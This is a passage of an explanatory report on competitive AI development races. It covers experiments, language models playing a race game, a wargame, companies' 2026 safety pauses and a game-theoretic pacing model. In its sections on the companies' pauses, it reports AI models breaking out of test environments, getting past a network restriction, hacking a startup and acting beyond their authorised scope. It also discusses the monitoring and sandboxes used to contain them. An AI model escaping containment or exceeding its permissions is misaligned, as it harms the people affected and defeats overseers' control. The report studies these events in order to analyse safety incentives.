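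Players could also mix their choices, which made restraint harder to sustain. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so a player who makes it earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

### The predictions that failed

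Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, which means they recorded them publicly before collecting the data. This stops researchers from presenting an unexpected pattern as one they had predicted. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

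Neither prediction held. The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Choices in the gambling task did not predict choices in the race.

A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33% chance of losing everything in one condition and a 51% chance in the other. Still, the result doesn't show that people ignore risk, because the study was too small to detect a slight difference, the most anyone could lose was a few pounds, and some participants may have seen how little a single Unsafe choice added to the danger.

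### Copying, falling behind and first moves

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that participants made from the second round onwards. A new experiment would have to confirm these exploratory findings, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some by chance.

The coefficients below come from their fullest regression. A positive coefficient means an Unsafe choice was more likely, and the third column gives the factor by which the odds of that choice changed.

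| Circumstance | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (0.192) | × 1.83 |
| Participant is one step further ahead | −0.296 (0.149) | × 0.74 |
| Extra effect of being one step further ahead if the participant's last choice was Unsafe | 0.466 (0.182) | × 1.59 |
| Participant chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (0.116) | × 1.24 |

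The clearest pattern is that participants copy their opponent's last move. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. The size of this effect depends on the method, though. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

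It is also hard to tell who was copying whom. Suppose Ann chooses Unsafe most of the time whatever happens, and Ben copies her. Ann's Unsafe choices will then tend to follow Ben's, so she will look like a copier too in the data. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their coefficients as associations, not causes.

The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). Among participants whose last choice was Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again (the second and third rows of the table sum to a positive number).

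Habitual risk-takers may move faster and therefore tend to be in the lead, which would hide some of the recklessness of people who have fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with contests, in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win. So it is plausible that falling behind makes people take more risk, but a good test would have to put people ahead or behind at random.

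Participants who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, although the association falls just short of significance once the regression includes the other factors. Together, all these factors explain very little of the variation in people's choices from round to round.

### When there was little to fear

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition, which was not in their original plan, after seeing that many people began with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponents. They had revised their model of imitation among competitors to match this behavior, and the revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk.

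People chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% condition, about eight percentage points more than in the other conditions. This fits the idea that competitors who are less afraid will cut more corners.

The comparison is weak support for that idea. It only just reaches significance after a correction for testing several pairs of conditions (p = 0.049), and the difference is no longer significant in the regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the conditions at different times and with different mixes of people: 69% of the participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The 10% condition also changes more than the level of fear, because two players who always chose Unsafe earned more in it than two who always chose Safe.

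Behaviour changed surprisingly little when the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%. The increase turned Unsafe from the most profitable choice into a ruinous one for players who kept choosing it, yet people still chose it more than half the time. In the formal models, by contrast, competitors know the risk and respond to it precisely.

### A disaster that everyone shares

In this experiment, a reckless company endangered only itself. A rival that fell behind lost the prize but kept its other earnings, and a setback for the winner did not affect it. A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that harms the loser too, so the experiment leaves out both the risk a reckless company imposes on others and the fear of a careless rival.

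In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested in the laboratory whether groups would reach a common target when everyone suffers if they miss it. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them, an average of €20 per person. If they succeeded, they kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If they failed, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

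At a 90% risk of loss, a player who paid nothing and whose group failed would keep €4 on average, while one who paid a fair share in a successful group would keep €20. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target. Contributions rose when the risk was high, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, but most groups narrowly missed the target, so they paid without removing the risk. At a 10% risk, players were better off if the group failed, since one who paid nothing would keep €36 on average.

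Groups cooperate much more when they know exactly how much they must do to avoid disaster. In experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a known dangerous threshold made cooperation "virtually assured". Cooperation held when groups were unsure how bad the consequences would be, but collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. If the same is true of AI, solved alignment could help competitors cooperate because they would know what level of safety is sufficient, while with a partial solution they would not.

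But players in these climate games face a shared disaster without a race, because they gain nothing from contributing less than the others except the money they save. Fernández Domingos and Han's game has a race but no shared disaster, so neither kind of game shows how people behave when they face both.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same two-player game, with the same model running both companies in a race. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

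Most models also kept to a few patterns of play, and in this sense they were more extreme than people. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven. GPT-5-nano used three of them in 95% of its records, and every record of Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with a Safe move by each player.

Claude Opus 5 behaved most like the calculating competitor in the formal models. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. According to the earnings table, these are the best choices for a player who expects the rival to do the same. Its choices changed far more with risk than people's did. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to risk, choosing Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level.

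Reading these results as the preferences of AI systems would be a mistake. When Pham and colleagues told some models to act as cautious or risk-loving executives, going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played.

Some models may not have followed the game properly either. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. We can infer little from that test about Claude Opus 5, which is much more capable and which they did not test this way. Five of the seven models in the main comparison were small, cheap versions, so "frontier" in the paper's subtitle does not describe most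 of them well.

The study also reanalysed the human data and found that the opponent's last move was the best single predictor of a person's next one. This is a useful check on the calculations of Fernández Domingos and Han, who also co-wrote this study, but it doesn't replicate the experiment because it uses the same participants.

### Experts who play at racing

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about competition to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they divide their research effort among projects and choose a few other actions, which may be secret. The game has an alignment tax because safety research takes effort away from capability research. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll decides whether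 it is safe. Unlike in the online experiment, one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending for everyone.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. In the games, companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, while often neglecting it themselves. Those close to the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. The person running the game explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait in almost every game, but no team in any game delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern.

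Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare and fragile. After the teams signed one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If knowing about the risk were enough to make people prioritize safety, some of these teams should have waited.

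The game's design may have discouraged them, however. Its designers built it to resemble a race, with victory conditions for each team, and intended companies to outrun governments that didn't act early. When that happens in play, it partly reflects the designers' assumption. Players also have only a few hours and don't have to live in the world that results, and a team that refuses to deploy on the last turn may never find out what would have happened if it had deployed.

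The record of the games is also thin. The three facilitators had written notes for only 17 of them, and they describe most patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. They also helped design the game, ran it, recalled what had happened and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

Games like this can't show how likely a real company is to cut corners. They are better for finding moves that the formal models leave out, such as stealing a rival's research, attacking the leader or persuading a government to pay the alignment tax. Organisers could also test the effect of that tax directly by running the game many times with a low tax and many times with a high one, and counting how often teams chose to do the safety research.

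## Have AI companies and governments cut safety under competitive pressure?

AI companies have far more to lose by slowing down than the people in the experiments, who raced for a few pounds, or the players of *Intelligence Rising*, who had only a game at stake. Since 2025 the companies have loosened some of their safety promises, and in 2026 two of them stopped work that they wanted to do. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, whose documents are good evidence of what their rules allow but weaker evidence of their motives.

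### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it must adopt when a model has them. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. The Decoder noted that this came shortly after press reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI now relied more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it still used some human testers.

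OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly supports this. Under it, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. It does slower work, such as probing by human experts, periodically or when an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends it. OpenAI explained that new training methods let it release better models more often, so its tests had to suit a "faster cadence". Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, and showing that safety suffered would require an example of a danger they missed. But OpenAI chooses how often to release models, and competition is one reason to release them often.

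The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented this as a response to shifts among the leading developers.

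The reasoning behind the clause is that once one dangerous system is available, another adds little danger. This applies better to misuse than to misalignment. A terrorist who already gets help from one company's model gains little from a second, but each misaligned system is another that might escape control. If a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI releases another with the same chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is almost 10%, provided their failures are independent. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk would therefore stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

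The clause also gives the least careful developer influence over the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts, and a rival releases a comparable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to block 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards nearly as weak as the worst developer's. Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

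OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and its accounts of its 2026 decisions describe tighter safeguards. OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes. In August 2026, however, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may be removed.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge

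Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a nonbinding policy, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic now says it will match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

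Anthropic's new rule is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety promise, because the company gave competition as the reason. The rule resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. With a three-month lead, Anthropic could delay for about three months before a rival caught up and the rule stopped requiring a delay. If two companies were level and both had this policy, neither would have to delay, however dangerous they thought the next model was.

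Government pressure is another possible explanation for the change of policy, but a less direct one than Kaplan's account. ArcaMax reports that at about the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, and officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use its software under the Defense Production Act without its consent. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to a timeline by The Next Web. But the officials wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's technology on the government's terms, and dropping a pledge about development did not give them that. The threats may still have made Anthropic's leaders more anxious about their position.

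Companies that weaken their safety pledges don't always weaken their safety practices. After Anthropic weakened its pledge, it held back Mythos and later released Fable 5, and its policy did not automatically determine either decision.

### Governments that would not slow the race

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development needed to slow down. President Trump objected. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 September, describes the White House as endorsing the race because it doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China.

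Refusing to slow an industry is different from cutting safety, since the government did not tell any company to drop a safeguard against misaligned AI. But the refusal puts companies that use safeguards at a greater competitive disadvantage, because no rule slows their rivals. February's threats against Anthropic are more direct evidence of a government asking for fewer restrictions, though those restrictions concerned military use of the model, not its alignment.

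Amodei (2026) shares part of the White House's reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he disagrees with the White House about how much room there is to slow down. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that moving from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

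Governments have also added safety duties during the race. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, test them against attack and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Business Standard, none of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves. The White House has set up an incident hotline with China and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. So the American government has accepted some oversight but resisted slowing development, the safety measure that would set it back most in a race.

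### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after its models had broken out of their test environments. After the first incident, in July, it paused some work with advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it paused internal work on its upcoming model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

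On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and that many projects related to Astra or to hacking remained stopped. Testing continued, but more slowly. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

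On 28 August, about three weeks after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. A forum post at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, warned that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities and judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it already had evidence about Astra. The halt therefore followed the framework, but OpenAI set the terms for ending the halt while it was under way.

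Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that early in September OpenAI asked for national rules and called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd. On 20 September another model in training got past a network restriction. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The pause did not cover its less capable models.

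OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Reuters reported in September that the company had planned to release it to the public in October, and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it acknowledges that the reviews slow its releases.

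OpenAI kept selling other products. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI also rates this model Critical, and had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. The release is not clearly a lapse, because restricting access reduces the danger of misuse. But it shows that pausing training for 11 days and withholding one model did not stop OpenAI from competing with other products.

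Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which they did not estimate. They added that the company had to decide without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. This second point matters more for the theory because it describes the stag hunt from inside a company. OpenAI might prefer to be careful if others were, but it could not see whether they were.

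### Anthropic's pause and its delayed model

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, but the company's statement to Axios mentioned only pauses in some training environments, the simulated settings where models practise. Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems for running models safely.

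Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, switched to safeguards and security. The teams had to meet certain security criteria before they could finish. Freezing new features is a commercial sacrifice for a company that sells software.

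The larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said the main aims were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a commentary site and not a strong source, says that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

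Smaller research projects continued during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety work, and the company was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers.

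Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it, and an 11-day pause like OpenAI's would use up about an eighth. These are upper limits, since starting late doesn't always delay the release by as much.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so Anthropic loses only the extra help the new one would have given them during those two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is about a fifth as long as the one he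 proposes.

### What rivals did meanwhile

The two companies' pauses in August probably overlapped. Anthropic paused for several weeks after incidents it reported in late July, and OpenAI's pause fell in the first half of August. If they did overlap, each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. The companies don't seem to have coordinated the timing, and Anthropic revealed its pause only after August ended.

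Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google describes the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, as first on one index of coding ability. These releases are consistent with the fear that a careful company loses ground. But Google could not have been responding to Anthropic's delay, which Anthropic announced 12 days after the last release.

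The secrecy matters because, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restraint spreads when one firm convincingly commits to it. If a company reveals a pause weeks later, its rivals can't respond with restraint while the pause lasts. The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test of the model because Google and OpenAI knew about it at least a month before it ended.

### Why the companies stopped

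The companies say they stopped because they were worried about safety. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. thezvi, a blogger who follows Anthropic closely, accepts part of Amodei's claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its hand. As an example of a promise that turned out to have a downside for the companies, he says both have let outside evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly to protect their secrets.

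Public incidents explain the timing of the August and September pauses better than a general concern for safety does. A company whose AI has just broken into someone else's systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, so a pause may protect its business as well as the public. OpenAI denied that its August measures were only a response to the July breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and evidence about Astra's hacking skills. Acting on that evidence is closer to prevention, because it concerns possible future harm.

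Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of prevention, if Amodei's account is right. He says that it was not prompted by a security incident or by any credible concern that one had happened. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. Still, the delay came after months of incidents and public criticism. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

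As far as the companies' accounts show, regulators did not order any of these pauses, and existing law does not limit how fast companies can develop AI. The law may have had an indirect effect, because a company that must publish its safety framework has more to lose by ignoring it. The hope of shaping future law may have mattered more. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants Congress to pass. Critics see an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a leading company helps write rules that burden its smaller rivals. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

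Investors could encourage or discourage delays. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. New shareholders might dislike a late product, but the money makes a delay easier to afford. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* suggests that a pause might attract investors, since Anthropic's earlier refusals, such as its resistance to the Pentagon, seem to have helped its reputation more than they hurt its revenue. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to the Associated Press.

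Companies also face pressure over safety from the people they try to hire. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few such messages. A pause that loses a company customers could therefore help it hire scarce researchers.

A company can have several of these motives at once, and one that pauses to protect its reputation still loses time. If incidents are the main cause, companies will sacrifice less for safety as memories fade. If reputation with staff and investors is the main cause, they will mainly adopt measures that outsiders can see. Concern for safety alone would lead them to adopt hidden measures too, even in years without incidents, but outsiders would find this hard to observe.

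### Skipping a method or not having one

Alignment was unsolved in most of these cases. A company that pauses because it doesn't know how to make a model safe gains time to find out. If alignment were solved, the company would already know how, but would be tempted to leave the method out. Some of the evidence that would distinguish these two situations is in the companies' documents.

OpenAI knew of two safeguards relevant to the later incidents at least 15 months before it applied them as strictly as it does now. Its April 2025 framework for misaligned models listed designing the system so that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm, and having people and other AI systems effectively oversee its actions. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI adopted both more fully. It now aims to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal use in which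 a model can operate tools.

That makes them the closest example on record of a known safety method that a company underused, but it doesn't prove that competition was the reason. OpenAI did use sandboxes before July, and they failed. The company may simply have misjudged the danger. Business Today reports that the incident made it realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. A company that wrongly thinks a safeguard is unnecessary would leave it out even without rivals. Investigators with access to internal records could look for memos from before the breach in which OpenAI rejected wider monitoring because of its cost or a rival's release date. Such memos would show that the race was responsible.

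The time a repair takes is another clue to whether a company already knew how to make it. Engineers who can install a safeguard in two or three weeks probably knew how to build it, as with much of the monitoring and isolation that the companies added in August. Fixing 18,000 vulnerabilities is also familiar work that mostly needs staff. But in mid-November, about two months after the first reports, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back, which suggests that nobody there had a quick way to make it stay within its authorised scope.

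Anthropic set security criteria for its reassigned teams in August, and Glaese promised that OpenAI's projects would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. If the companies published such criteria in advance, outsiders could see whether paused work resumed because the safeguards were ready or because a rival had just released something better.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring is better evidence than any pause of whether companies will accept the overhead of a known safety method. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing. That is twice the level that worried Leike, and OpenAI accepted it while rivals were still racing. But the August measures dealt mainly with work inside the laboratory, where Leike expected companies to tolerate much more overhead, and OpenAI accepted the increase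 only after a breach.

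## Does fear of misalignment hold competitors back?

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents that alarmed the companies. If alignment were solved, companies would have less to fear and might stop pausing. The more fear restrains them now, the more that would matter.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh work out conditions under which firms would slow down without such an agreement. Tan, by contrast, concludes that fear of a shared disaster doesn't slow a race at all.

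### A threshold that rises with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so the trailing firm adds no danger by catching up.

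A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits in proportion to exp(αA − βB). Its profits rise at the rate α with its own progress and fall at the rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

This resembles a world in which developers can make a system of any capability safe if they wait long enough. The wait is the alignment tax. Firms that wait advance along the threshold at speed *g*, and Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

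Consider an example with invented numbers. Let one unit of capability be what a firm can develop in a year at full speed. The threshold rises by half a unit a year, so *g* is 0.5. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2, let firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20% a year, and if both pace, at 10%. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth a year but exposes the firms to the hazard. They prefer to race together if the hazard is below 0.1 a year and to pace together if it is above. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

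Whether racing can persist when both firms would rather pace depends on a higher cutoff. Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival races regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up half a unit of capability a year, which lowers its profit growth by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 a year. Slowing alone costs twice as much as slowing together, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits. The leader will slow down against such a rival only if the hazard is above 0.2, or in general (1 − g)α.

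The table gives results for three levels of hazard. The value columns show what each course of action is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit, when both firms start at the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can persist | Chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only | 39% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing | 78% if they race, 0 if they pace |
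| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only | 0 |

At a hazard of 0.05, the cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The least dangerous technology in the table leads to many disasters, even though the most dangerous one leads to none. The extra growth at 0.05 is worth more to the firms than the risk, so they aren't making a mistake. But they count only their own lost profits, and everyone else who would suffer in the disaster might prefer that they paced.

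### Why a frightened rival makes it safer to slow down

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may go slightly above the threshold but then waits, giving up its lead. Once the firms are level, they advance along the threshold together. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, both pause until it reaches them.

At intermediate hazard, this works only if each firm expects the other to follow the same strategy. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different parameters from those above, in which a leader slows down, its rival keeps racing, and the leader starts racing again when the rival catches up. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. So a firm may refuse to slow down alone even when doing so would leave it only slightly worse off.

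When the hazard is high, a firm depends less on its rival's goodwill. If the firm falls slightly behind, the rival becomes the leader and alone determines how dangerous the technology is. A leader that fears losing its own profits will then slow down out of self-interest, which also benefits the firm behind. A threat to race forever is therefore no longer believable, and only pacing remains an equilibrium of the two patterns.

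Fear of misalignment holds firms back only if they feel it early enough, because a system already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two equally advanced firms that expect each other to pause will do so only if the threshold will reach them within about a year. At a hazard of 0.30, they will wait up to about 2.3 years. In this model, firms have no reason to stop if they discover the danger only after going far beyond what they can make safe.

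*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes this kind of danger, a *state hazard* that comes from having a model in the world, from a *step hazard*, which comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. A pause removes a step hazard at once but leaves a state hazard in place, so firms have more to gain from a prompt pause when the danger comes from training the next model.

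It is unclear whether present AI is dangerous enough for fear to hold competitors back. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% over a full-speed takeoff (a period of very rapid progress). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if states race. Spread over three years, the first figure is a hazard of about 0.46 a year and the second about 0.05. With the invented numbers above, firms would pace in the first case and race in the second. Two firms that disagreed this much about the danger might both be acting sensibly by their own estimates, and neither could count on the other to slow down.

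### Two kinds of alignment progress

In this model, alignment research can make the threshold rise faster, so that developers know sooner how to make a more capable system safe. It can also lower the hazard above the threshold, so that a system nobody fully knows how to align is less likely to cause a disaster. Monitoring and sandboxes probably do more to lower the hazard, and methods that make a system reliably follow its developer's intent do more to raise the threshold.

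These changes have opposite effects on restraint. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.1. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.15 and better monitoring halves it to 0.075.

| | Hazard 0.15 | Hazard 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold rises at 0.5 a year** | Racing or pacing | Racing only |
| **Threshold rises at 0.75 a year** | Pacing only | Racing or pacing |

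A faster threshold favours pacing because firms that pace give up less growth. A lower hazard favours racing because firms have less to fear. Halving the hazard alone raises the chance of disaster in ten years from 0 to 53% if the firms were pacing before, because they start racing, but lowers it from 78% to 53% if they were already racing. Research that lowers the hazard can therefore do harm or good, depending on whether fear was holding firms back. The harmful case is a stronger form of risk compensation, because the firms abandon a safe arrangement altogether instead of offsetting only part of the added safety.

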